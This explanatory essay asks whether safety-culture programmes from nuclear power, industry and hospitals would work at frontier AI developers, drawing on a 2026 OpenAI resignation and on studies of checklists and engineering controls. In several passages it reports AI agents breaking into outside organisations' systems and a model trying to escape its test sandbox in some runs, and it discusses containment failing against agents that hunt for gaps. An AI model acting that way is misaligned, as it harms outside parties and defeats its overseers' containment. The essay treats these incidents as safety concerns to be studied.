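# Applying safety culture interventions from industry and hospitals to frontier AI developers

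## What is safety culture, and why is it now an issue at AI companies?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats hazards when nobody is checking. The term came out of the inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Airlines, refineries, hospitals and factories have since run programmes to improve it, such as staff training, error-reporting schemes and visits by managers to the shop floor, and researchers have evaluated some of them. In 2026 people began to ask publicly whether such programmes would help frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. That summer, AI systems under test broke into the computers of outside organisations, and some employees resigned from the leading companies to warn about it.

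David Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture for his resignation in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His job gave him a good view of what OpenAI was ready to claim about each model before release, but a weaker view of how engineers in the research groups worked from day to day.

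### Robinson's charge and the replies

OpenAI calls its method "iterative deployment": it releases a system, watches for problems and improves the guardrails in response. Robinson calls this trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", a line that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relayed from TechCrunch. If a company builds a guardrail only after a problem appears, the problem has to happen at least once. That is tolerable while each failure is small, and Robinson said in a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that the method had worked well for chatbots. But he argued that failures grow as systems become more capable, and cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who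 expects the next failure to be no worse than the last has little reason to accept this argument.

He attributed the method to a mindset. He said that OpenAI's staff have succeeded through extreme confidence, and that their approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" (quoted by Mint in *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). This claim is about a shared assumption. "Culture" describes it better than "policy" because a company could follow its safety policy fully and still hold that assumption.

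Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in keeping airplanes or nuclear reactors safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the essay at length in his newsletter thezvi, added that to his knowledge Anthropic and Google do not hire such people either. Neither man counted such employees, and Robinson worked in one part of a large company, so he could have missed some. Still, he oversaw a dozen safety reports and should have met such people if they had any part in the decisions. A company could easily rebut the claim by naming a few.

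Robinson instead wants AI developers to operate like a nuclear plant or a large airport, with redundancy (backups behind each safeguard) and "careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. On the radio he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Other safeguards stand between that slip and a crash, and he sees no comparable safeguards at AI companies. Engadget's headline is only partly right to present this as a call for regulation. In his essay, Robinson asked readers to look deeper than rules or new laws, although he told WBOI that governments could make redundancy an expectation.

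Besides outside expertise, Robinson asked for new science that would ensure models make safe choices when people are not watching, a problem researchers call alignment. He wanted that science in place before anyone builds systems much more capable than today's, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to solve the problem. Mowshowitz, who expects far worse dangers than Robinson does, thinks the culture Robinson is asking for would have suited the systems of six months earlier but will not be enough for what comes next.

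OpenAI's answer was mostly about conduct. A spokesperson told reporters that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) lists the measures the spokesperson described to Bloomberg: tighter security in research and testing systems, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring of models. Constantin also notes that OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which gives some support to the claim about holding models back. This counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because the company stopped the model before release instead of learning from a public failure. The spokesperson gave no answer about the lack of aviation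 or nuclear experience among OpenAI's staff, at least in the parts of the reply that the press printed.

Joshua Achiam agreed with much of the criticism. He was OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. In a post that thezvi reproduced, he called the core of the critique, that safety engineering from other fields has not taken enough root in AI, "substantial and correct". But he attributed the problem to changed circumstances, writing that practices that worked a year ago for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents and that every organisation has to improve. He did not endorse the word "broken" in the post. Robinson also allowed that the need is new. Mowshowitz disagreed with both of them on this, arguing that a company ought to prepare for hazards before they arrive.

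Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, then had a sharper exchange with roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. Brundage wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment, which perhaps made sense for a while around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. Roon told him not to regret it. He said the method had been a massive success, and that if it has now become too dangerous to build much larger systems, the industry will have learned that through iterative deployment. Brundage conceded that people mean very different things by the phrase. He didn't object to getting some real-world experience, but he regretted the "license to sloppiness" that the idea gave.

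The underlying disagreement is over what a company learns from a launch. Brundage accepts that a company should learn from experience what it cannot learn any other way. He objects to shipping a product with known flaws, because that speeds up the release without teaching the company anything more. Roon's defence does not cover that case, and it assumes that the harm from learning through launches is bearable, which Robinson doubts. Brundage's distinction is useful because an outsider could apply it by finding out whether the developer knew of a flaw before launch, and what the launch revealed that testing could not have.

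Brundage added that the problem goes beyond OpenAI. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with real effort on its culture, but reported talking with staff there who expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. Those are impressions from conversations and should be given only limited weight.

### Where the term came from

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had switched off several protections, and the reactor exploded. Later that year the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the accident. In the report, the group mostly blamed operators who had broken the rules.

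In 1991 the group defined safety culture as, roughly, whatever in the character and attitudes of organisations and individuals gives nuclear safety the attention its significance deserves, ahead of other aims. In 1992 it revised its account of Chernobyl. It now gave far more weight to the reactor's design, found that some of the operators' steps had broken no rule in force at the time, and extended its criticism of culture from the plant to the organisations that designed and regulated Soviet reactors. Read in this later way, safety culture covers the people who design a system and set its limits at least as much as the people who operate it, so a course that teaches junior staff to be careful doesn't address most of it.

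Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and easier to measure. It is how high a priority staff currently perceive safety to be. Researchers usually measure it by survey, a practice that dates to 1980, when the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar published a questionnaire he had tried in 20 industrial companies. Whether an engineer agrees that "my manager would back me if I asked to delay a launch" is part of climate, while what she does about an odd line in a log when nobody would know she had seen it is part of culture. Climate can change within weeks after an accident or a change of boss, and people may shade their survey answers if they think the boss will read them. Robinson did not survey anyone. His essay infers something about the culture from his own perception of the climate, and he may well be right.

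Production pressure, another term from the safety culture literature, is the pull of deadlines, revenue and rivals towards working faster or with fewer checks. The day before the Chernobyl explosion, a grid controller in Kyiv delayed the planned test for hours because the region needed the electricity, which left the test to the night shift. People had complained of production pressure at OpenAI before Robinson's essay. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 saying that safety culture had taken second place to "shiny products". Robinson also gave the pace of work as his reason for leaving. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed to fight for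 a change of thinking but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a nurse noticing just before an injection that the syringe holds the wrong drug. Near misses are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so an organisation can learn from them, but only if somebody records them. AI companies seem to have many. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Each attempt that the sandbox stopped would count as a near miss.

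Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents in a hazardous system, as distinct from everyday injuries to workers. Confusing the two contributed to deaths at BP's Texas City refinery, where a falling injury rate reassured managers in the years before an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Staff at AI developers work at desks and have few everyday injuries, and a low injury rate doesn't show whether a company's models are under control. Many evaluations of culture programmes use everyday injuries as an outcome, so how much of the published evidence applies to AI depends on which kind of safety each study measured.

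### What can go wrong at a frontier developer

Misuse, in which a person gets a model to help with something harmful, is the hazard closest to ordinary crime. Robinson's examples on the radio were attacks on power and water supplies, which he expects people using AI, or the AI itself, to be able to carry out. A developer can train the model to refuse, monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour and restrict the model's most dangerous functions to vetted customers. Most victims are outside the company, so it can make mistakes for a long time without being affected by them.

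Theft of a model's weights removes those defences at once. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a copy of them is in effect a copy of the model. A thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall it. Guarding against theft means limiting which employees can reach the files and how. Researchers in a hurry tend to find such limits a nuisance, so security depends on habit as well as technology.

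AI agents, which take actions on their own through software tools, pose another hazard. An agent may exceed its authority by going somewhere its operators did not allow or by pursuing a task in a way they would have forbidden, as in the Hugging Face incident. The most extreme form of this hazard is loss of control, in which a system pursues its own aims and people cannot shut it down. Robinson said on the radio that this worries him most, though he thinks it is still some way off. In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown, while AI companies work with far less redundancy than a nuclear plant.

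### What would have to carry over

In comparing AI companies with nuclear plants and airports, he is proposing to move a practice from one setting to another. A programme that worked elsewhere relied on some mechanism and some conditions, and anyone expecting the same result at an AI company first needs to check whether both are present there.

In his own example of the tired mechanic, redundancy protects the passengers because a second inspector is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same aircraft. An independent check like this works only if the errors are largely unrelated and the hazard, like a loose bolt, does not react to the check. It should work about as well at an AI company as in aircraft maintenance when the problem is a human slip, such as an engineer leaving a test environment connected to the internet. A second engineer, or an automatic check of the settings, would catch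 many of these slips.

The second condition is in doubt when the sandbox contains a capable agent. Robinson told WBOI that companies are training systems with a great ability to break out of sandboxes, and asked what happens if they become better at escaping than people are at containing them. Several layers of containment are still better than one, but an agent that searches for gaps may get through all of them. Multiplying the layers' small individual failure rates would then greatly underestimate the risk. The airport's practice therefore carries over well to one hazard but perhaps poorly to another at the same company. Nobody appears to have published a controlled evaluation of a culture programme inside an AI company, so for now claims that an intervention will work there depend on this kind of reasoning.

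## What have culture programmes achieved in industry and hospitals?

The widest survey of workplace safety programmes is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review, meaning that it set out to find and grade every eligible evaluation. The reviewers searched up to July 2015 for studies that measured injuries or something closely tied to them, such as unsafe behaviour. They kept 100 studies covering 120 interventions. In 16 studies, researchers assigned people or workplaces to the programme at random, 30 compared a group in the programme with a group outside it, and 54 followed injury figures over time. The reviewers graded about a third of the evaluations as high quality and 42% as low.

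None of the 100 studies tested a change in safety culture. The reviewers suspect this is partly because researchers have not agreed on how to define an organisation's safety culture or how to change it. The review does cover much of what companies do when they say they are improving their culture, such as training, coaching and feedback from managers, and it compares these measures with the alternatives.

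### The hierarchy of controls

The reviewers' results fit the hierarchy of controls, a ranking safety specialists already used that orders measures by how little they depend on people taking care. Removing the hazard ranks highest, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous. Next are engineering controls, which put a barrier between people and the hazard, such as a guard over a saw blade. Administrative controls (rules, procedures and work schedules) rank lower, and training and protective equipment are near the bottom because they fail whenever somebody forgets. Dyreborg and colleagues, who counted removal and replacement as engineering controls, found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than any other approach. Measures aimed at a group or a whole organisation worked better than measures aimed at individuals.

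Hospital needles show why the worker's choice matters. Nurses and doctors can catch infections by pricking themselves with used needles, so manufacturers designed needles with a shield. In one study, a hospital trained its staff on the new needles and then removed the old ones, and needle injuries fell by 51%. An 800-bed hospital in Texas introduced safer devices but kept the old ones available, and injuries fell by 22%. These were different hospitals, so other things could explain the gap. But the reviewers found the same pattern when they pooled the controlled studies of equipment that protects people without any decision on their part. The odds of injury with the equipment were about a third of the odds without it (odds ratio 0.31).

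Logging in West Virginia allows a comparison of two safety measures within one industry and state. Some companies replaced chainsaws with feller-bunchers, machines that cut trees while the operator sits inside, and their odds ratio for injury was 0.27 compared with the rest of the state's loggers. A separate state initiative gave company representatives eight hours of training, sent visitors to check safety practices and offered incentives. Its odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fair-sized effect in either direction. Companies that could afford the machines may have been safer anyway. However, a cab protects its operator from falling trees, while even much greater wealth would not obviously change how often trees hit workers using chainsaws.

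Programmes aimed at individuals generally did poorly. In a trial of 4,000 US postal workers, classes and individual coaching on how to protect their backs did not reduce injuries. One exception was a course for Swedish telephone repair workers who drove for their job. It took nearly eight hours, mostly in real traffic, and included practice in a skid simulator. Over two years the odds ratio for road accidents was 0.60. The drivers practised a specific skill for dealing with a specific hazard, whereas many of the weaker programmes tried to reduce all injuries through general training. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that training does not work without other efforts.

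Safety climate work, the closest thing in the review to a culture programme, had modest results. Eleven studies tested ways to raise the priority staff believed safety had. Seven used group goals and feedback, and the reviewers found limited evidence that these had no effect. The other four worked through leaders, with limited evidence of little to moderate effect. All eleven covered a year or less, which the reviewers classed as short-term. In one trial, feedback to supervisors sharply reduced minor injuries, but across the group the reviewers found no clear relationship between climate scores and injuries. A rise in a company's survey scores may therefore not mean that its accidents will fall.

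The hierarchy describes how well controls work on average, and some measures near the bottom have worked very well. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who still broke the rule after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. Eye protection is a weak control when workers decide for themselves whether to wear it, and the rule removed that choice. The study followed only one company and had no comparison group, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a steep fall right after the rule was introduced.

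The review's evidence for engineering controls was strongest over periods of up to three years. Beyond that, it was thinner and partly pointed to small effects. The outcomes were mostly everyday injuries; only four studies looked at fatal accidents, and none came from offshore oil. The review therefore gives good reason to prefer engineering controls such as machine guards to safety posters, but it provides little direct information about process safety.

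### Michigan's result and England's

Hospitals have gone further than factories in evaluating programmes explicitly meant to change culture. The most famous of these programmes began in Michigan. Doctors in intensive care often deliver drugs through a central line, a tube threaded into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) tested a package built on five practices. Staff washed their hands, cleaned the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, covered the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, preferred a vein below the collarbone, and removed lines once the patient no longer needed them. Each unit also received a programme meant to change how its staff worked together.

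The research summary *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports infections per 1,000 days that patients spent with a catheter. The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, and the average fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The average was almost three times the median at the start, so some units with very high rates accounted for much of the problem, and probably much of the improvement.

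The Michigan study had no control group, so it could not show that the programme caused the fall. Later work made it more likely that it did. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes an analysis that compared 95 of the Michigan hospitals with 364 in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Michigan group, but deaths within 30 days did not. A trial elsewhere that randomly assigned hospitals to the programme found improvement beyond the general downward trend.

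England then tried to repeat the result. Its programme, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units, which joined in four waves so that later units could serve as a comparison for earlier ones. The final rate in adult units was 1.48 infections per 1,000 days, practically the same as Michigan's. But units still waiting to join improved just as fast as those that had joined. Infections that patients had picked up outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same rate. The programme's own evaluation, *Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013), concluded that the reduction was likely part of a wider trend across the health system.

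English patients ended up about as safe from these infections as Michigan's, but less of the improvement could be credited to the programme. Michigan's before-and-after design could not have shown whether the same was true there. The English units waiting to join may also have heard about the programme and started making changes early, in which case a comparison with them would understate its effect.

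While the programme ran, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 hospital units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 staff. They judged that the programme transformed one unit, boosted efforts already under way in five and changed little in the other 11. They based this on what staff credited to the programme, not on infection rates. One of the paper's authors, Julian Bion, had helped to lead the programme, which if anything makes the unflattering findings more believable.

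### Why the effect shrank

Much of the improvement had already happened before the English programme began. The first English wave started at 3.7 infections per 1,000 days, less than half of Michigan's 7.7. England had required hospitals to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, since 2001. In 2007 the health department had issued instructions for central lines that contained nearly the same practices as the new programme. One consultant said that wearing a hat was basically the only difference. In any given month almost two-thirds of the units reported no infections, which left little room for improvement.

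The English programme was also less intensive than the original. Michigan's units began with six weeks of weekly calls and then met every six months for up to two days. The English units attended two training events, each of a day or less, and did not meet one another again. The organisers gave up on teleconferences because so few people joined. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should use the checklist while putting in the line, instead of filling it in afterwards as an audit, and only two consistently used it that way. Just three displayed their infection rates where staff could see them. The programme asked each unit to form a safety team of doctors, nurses and a senior executive, but one unit's team communicated only by email. Counting the units that signed up would not have revealed these gaps.

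Many staff in England felt that the programme belonged to somebody else. A government agency ran it, after years of infection targets that many clinicians had found punitive, whereas a university and the state hospital association had run Michigan's. One consultant complained that it was "dumped on top of us from above". In one unit somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Some staff suspected that officials would use the infection figures to shame hospitals, despite assurances that the data were only for learning. Hospital executives strengthened that suspicion when they cared only whether the data had arrived.

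Staff in the transformed unit had tried to improve before and failed, and they believed they had no real problem with infections. When they counted, their rate was far worse than they had thought. A young consultant built a team of doctors and nurses and had a senior nurse watch each line insertion, with permission to interrupt. The rule applied to consultants too, and they made sure junior doctors saw them being watched. The unit's high infection rate fell to zero. In another unit with the same checklist, a junior doctor described putting in lines with only a pair of gloves because the consultant on duty did it that way and would make the day miserable for anyone who objected.

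Counting infections did not always lead units to improve. Some units with high rates dismissed the data as poor, and others took low rates as proof that nothing needed to change, even though their counts were not accurate enough to show it. Michigan had asked infection-control staff from outside the unit to report the figures, while England let each unit choose its own method. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later surveillance study, reports a 60% fall in adult units during the programme but also substantial differences in how units detected, diagnosed and reported infections. Some of the measured fall may therefore come from how units counted infections.

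### The surgical checklist

The surgical checklist had a similar history, although its first study looked even better. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. Surgical teams went through 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient left the room. The items included confirming who the patient was and counting the sponges. Between about 3,700 patients treated before the change and about 3,950 treated after it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

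This was another before-and-after study without a control group, in hospitals that had volunteered and knew researchers were watching. The fall in deaths was surprisingly large for a list that takes a few minutes to read. The researchers could not say how much of the fall came from the items on the list, such as giving antibiotics on time, and how much from people in the room talking to each other.

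Checklists faced a harder test in Ontario after the province began to require hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. In a 2014 study in the same journal, David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The 30-day death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

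Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety research, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the checklist probably failed because teams were not really using it. This is plausible, since a nurse can tick 19 boxes without anyone pausing, and a hospital that must publish its compliance has an incentive to make sure they are ticked. But Ontario also started with a much lower death rate than the first eight hospitals, which left less room for improvement, and three months is not long for surgeons to change their habits. The study can't separate these explanations. It does show that reported compliance can be nearly perfect while outcomes barely change, which should worry any organisation that uses completed forms as evidence of safety.

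### Team training, leader visits and a hospital group at zero

Hospitals often try to improve culture directly, through courses in teamwork and communication or by sending executives to talk to ward staff about hazards. *Interventions to Increase Patient Safety in Long-Term Care Facilities* (Świtalski, Wnuk and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2013 review of such programmes by Sallie Weaver and colleagues. The review covered 33 studies, of which 27 only compared scores before and after, and three were randomised trials. Team training improved safety culture scores in 16 of 20 studies, and broader packages for a whole ward did so in six of eight. The scores came from staff questionnaires, so they measured safety climate. The review grouped executive visits with joint ward rounds by several professions (eight studies), so it is hard to tell what the visits achieved alone. Weaver and colleagues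 judged the strength of the evidence to be low. In *What effect do safety culture interventions have on health care workers*, Finn, Mellon and colleagues (2022) also describe the evidence on such programmes as weak and their link to patient outcomes as inconsistent. These programmes probably improve what staff say about safety, but it is much less certain that they reduce harm to patients.

Closer supervision of the work itself has somewhat better support. Świtalski and colleagues also summarise a review in which supervision of clinical staff by more experienced colleagues was associated with a 32% lower risk of death after surgery, across nine studies. The studies were observational, so the association may exist because better hospitals supervise more. They also report that structured forms for handing a patient from one nurse to the next reduced medication errors only slightly.

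Hospital groups sometimes report much more dramatic results. Genesis Health System, a five-hospital group based in Iowa, reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years of management and culture work. It counted an event as serious if staff departed from the standard of care and the patient suffered more than minor temporary harm. Genesis had no comparison group, and England's waiting units show how much can improve without the programme in question. The count also depends on someone judging whether staff departed from the standard, and people who work for years towards a target of zero may come to judge this differently without any dishonesty. Genesis's patients may well have become safer, but these results cannot establish by how much or why.

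Financial incentives can distort injury counts in the same way. When one US hospital brought in lifting equipment to protect nurses' backs, reported injuries dropped immediately, although staff hardly used the equipment. Dyreborg and colleagues thought the drop fitted better with the hospital's decision to start charging each unit for its staff's injuries.

### What the successful programmes had in common

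A programme against slips and falls in US hospitals, also in the Campbell review, shows how combining several measures can succeed. The team studied how staff were falling and found several causes. They then changed floors, cleaning and ice removal, gave slip-resistant shoes to the staff at highest risk, and ran an awareness campaign. Injuries from slips, trips and falls fell by 58% over the ten-year study, which the researchers checked against national figures for hospitals. By contrast, managers on a large bridge and tunnel project ran safety campaigns with awards for the safest site. Most workers knew about the campaigns, but only 10% said they had changed how they worked. Injuries fell by about a quarter, a result of borderline statistical significance.

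The hospitals knew which hazard they were targeting and had good reason to expect their remedies, such as better flooring, to work. Michigan's programme had the same advantages, since researchers had already linked each of its five practices to fewer infections. The postal workers' back classes lacked a proven remedy. Regulation also seems to need a proven remedy. A US law that required safer needles coincided with a clear fall in needle injuries, but the reviewers found no convincing benefit from another that required training for surface miners.

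The evidence that feedback works by itself is weaker. In Michigan and in England's transformed unit, staff could see their own infection rate change in response to what they did. Yet the climate studies that relied mainly on group goals and feedback showed no effect on injuries. Feedback seems to help when people believe the figures and can do something effective about them. The figures probably also have to measure the harm itself or something very close to it, because Ontario's hospitals reported excellent checklist use without a significant reduction in deaths or complications.

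The programmes that worked also changed what people did at the moment of danger. The loggers worked from a machine, the nurses had only the safer needle to pick up, and the consultant putting in a central line had a nurse beside him with permission to stop him. The last example is the closest to a change in culture, and it suggests that culture and engineering can work together. The consultant's authority made it possible for the nurse to interrupt, and the checklist specified when she should. None of these studies varied the components one at a time, so this explanation of why the programmes worked is inferred from comparing them afterwards.

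## What has to be true for a finding to carry over to an AI company?

A checklist is much easier to copy than the English consultant's willingness to let a nurse interrupt him, and an AI company that took only the checklist from his unit might get none of the benefit. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and several co-authors have written guides to judging whether a policy that worked in one place will work in another. Their central claim is that a cause produces its effect only together with supporting factors.

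### Supporting factors

The main example in Hardie and Cartwright's *Evidence alone is not enough* (2012) is class size. Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, but when California quickly cut class sizes on a large scale, the policy failed. Schools needed many more teachers and hired less experienced ones. They also needed more classrooms, and took the space from other activities that had helped children read. Tennessee's result was true, but it depended on good teachers and spare rooms. For this reason, Deaton and Cartwright (2017), in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, want trials to help researchers discover why something works as well as whether it does.

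Anyone borrowing a policy also has to describe it at the right level of generality. In Tamil Nadu, a programme gave the mothers of badly nourished children food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it, and nutrition improved. The same programme did not improve nutrition in Bangladesh, where the mother-in-law runs the household. She got the food but not the lessons, and the food might go to her sons. If planners had described the Indian programme as help for whoever runs the household, they would have known to give the food and lessons to the mother-in-law.

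With the central-line checklist, the nurse watching the doctor could recognise a missed step and had nothing to fear from pointing it out. An AI company has no counterpart to that pairing, but it could give the same job to a security engineer who doesn't report to the research team's manager.

A policy can change the conditions it relies on. In *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, Cartwright and Stegenga (2011) discuss bicycle helmets. Cyclists who wear helmets have fewer head injuries, yet places that made helmets compulsory saw no clear fall in head injuries. One possible reason is that drivers leave less room for cyclists in helmets, and the cyclists take more risks. Something similar could happen if an AI company adds a second check on its test environments and engineers become less careful because they know a colleague will look.

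Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, advise planners to write out every step between a policy and its intended result, and to list what each step needs, what could stop or weaken it, and what would protect it. If an AI company introduces a checklist for sandboxes, an engineer has to go through it before a test starts and notice, say, that a network connection is still open. The team leader then has to hold the test until somebody closes the connection. The check fails if engineers fill in the checklist afterwards, as staff in many of the English units did. The engineer may miss the connection if the checklist does not mention it, and the team leader may not wait if a launch is due that week. Software that blocks the test while the connection is open would protect the final step.

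Cartwright and Stegenga compare the reasoning behind a policy to a towing chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Excellent evidence that checklists help nurses would be little help in predicting whether a team leader at an AI company will delay a test. Before starting a programme, a company can look for weak links by imagining that the programme has already failed and asking how. Hardie and Cartwright recommend this exercise, known as a premortem, though they admit it has little theory behind it.

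### Reweighting an effect

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim treat the same problem mathematically. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers like to list threats to generalising a result but rarely state the assumptions that would justify it. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles of a treatment whose effect depends on age. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, researchers can predict New York's result by taking the result at each age and averaging it over the ages of New Yorkers:

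P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

In this formula, x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. P is for Los Angeles and P\* for New York, and "do(x)" means that someone gave people the treatment, as in a trial, instead of observing who chose to take it. The effect in the new place is the average of the effects in each condition (here, age group), weighted by that condition's share in the new place.

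A checklist can work equally well on the tasks that suit it in a hospital and an AI lab, yet reduce total errors much less in the lab if those tasks are a smaller share of the work. As an invented example, suppose a checklist halves errors on tasks that have a known correct step and does nothing for other tasks, and that errors are equally common on both. If tasks with a known correct step make up 80% of the work on a hospital ward, total errors fall by 0.80 × 50% = 40%. If they make up 15% of the work in an AI lab, total errors fall by 0.15 × 50% = 7.5%.

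That 7.5% could still matter a lot, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the lab's 15% includes setting up test environments and controlling access to model weights, and that errors on these tasks lead to 60% of its serious incidents (also an invented figure). If halving the errors halves the incidents they cause, serious incidents fall by 30%. To use the formula properly, an AI company would have to know where its serious incidents start, because how its staff divide their hours is a poor substitute for that information.

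The formula also goes wrong when the condition is only a proxy for what matters. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example that replaces age with language skill, which has no influence on the treatment but tends to go with age. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same skill, so averaging by skill can give the wrong answer. Written procedures could mislead an AI company in the same way. The procedure for inserting a central line is based on research linking each practice to fewer infections, but a procedure for testing a new model's dangerous abilities may record somebody's best guess. A company that counted both as tasks with a known correct step would expect too much from the checklist.

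Reweighting a study's results doesn't help if the new setting has a condition the study never covered. Statisticians call the requirement that a study cover every relevant condition positivity, and it comes up repeatedly in the studies that *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* reviews. The bacteria in hospital trials don't look for another way in because a nurse is watching, but an AI agent that searches for gaps in its sandbox does roughly that. The hospital studies therefore provide no estimate of how well an intervention works under that condition.

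### A hospital, a refinery and an AI lab

To decide whether a result can transfer, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two places. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), they give a procedure that uses the diagram to produce a formula for transferring the result or show that none exists. If every mechanism might differ, the original study is useless and the new place has to run its own. Nobody seems to have drawn such a diagram for safety programmes at AI companies. The table makes a cruder comparison.

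| Condition | Hospital ward | Refinery | AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | Most tasks recur, many with a tested correct step | Steady running is routine; start-ups and repairs are less so | Test set-up, access control and launch approval recur; much research does not |
| Knowledge of the hazard | Good for infections and drug errors | Good for familiar chemicals and equipment, weaker for unusual combinations | Partial, and each new model may have untested abilities |
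| Speed of feedback | Days for an infection | Seconds for a pressure reading, often many years for a large accident | Quick when monitoring catches a failure; slow or absent for theft and some misuse |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly patients, whom staff meet | Workers, then neighbours | Mostly outsiders whom staff never meet |
| Professional licensing | Doctors and nurses can lose the right to practise | Varies by job and country | None for researchers as such |
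| Regulation | Long-established inspection and reporting | Specific laws on major hazards | New and uneven |
| Can the hazard act? | No; bacteria adapt but do not plan | No | Yes, if it is a capable agent or a human attacker |

Poor feedback is probably the biggest obstacle to carrying a finding over, after the hazard's ability to act. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI and lists four things that anyone controlling a hazardous process needs: a goal, a means of acting, a way to observe what is happening and a sound model of the process. The transformed English unit had all four, since its staff wanted fewer infections, could interrupt an insertion, counted the infections and understood how bacteria get into a line. An AI developer trying to prevent misuse has a goal and can close accounts, but it does not fully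 understand a new model. It also sees only part of what users do with the answers, and nothing once somebody has stolen the weights. The unit's method of counting harm and adjusting its practice should therefore work better for badly configured test environments than for stolen models.

Refineries resemble AI companies more than hospitals do in the size of the accidents they need to prevent, but hospitals are more similar in who gets hurt. Refinery workers can die in the accidents they fail to prevent, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. Doctors' mistakes mostly harm other people, as AI researchers' mistakes would. But doctors see their patients get worse and can lose their licences over it. AI researchers usually face neither, so programmes that depended on staff feeling the consequences of their mistakes may work less well at AI companies.

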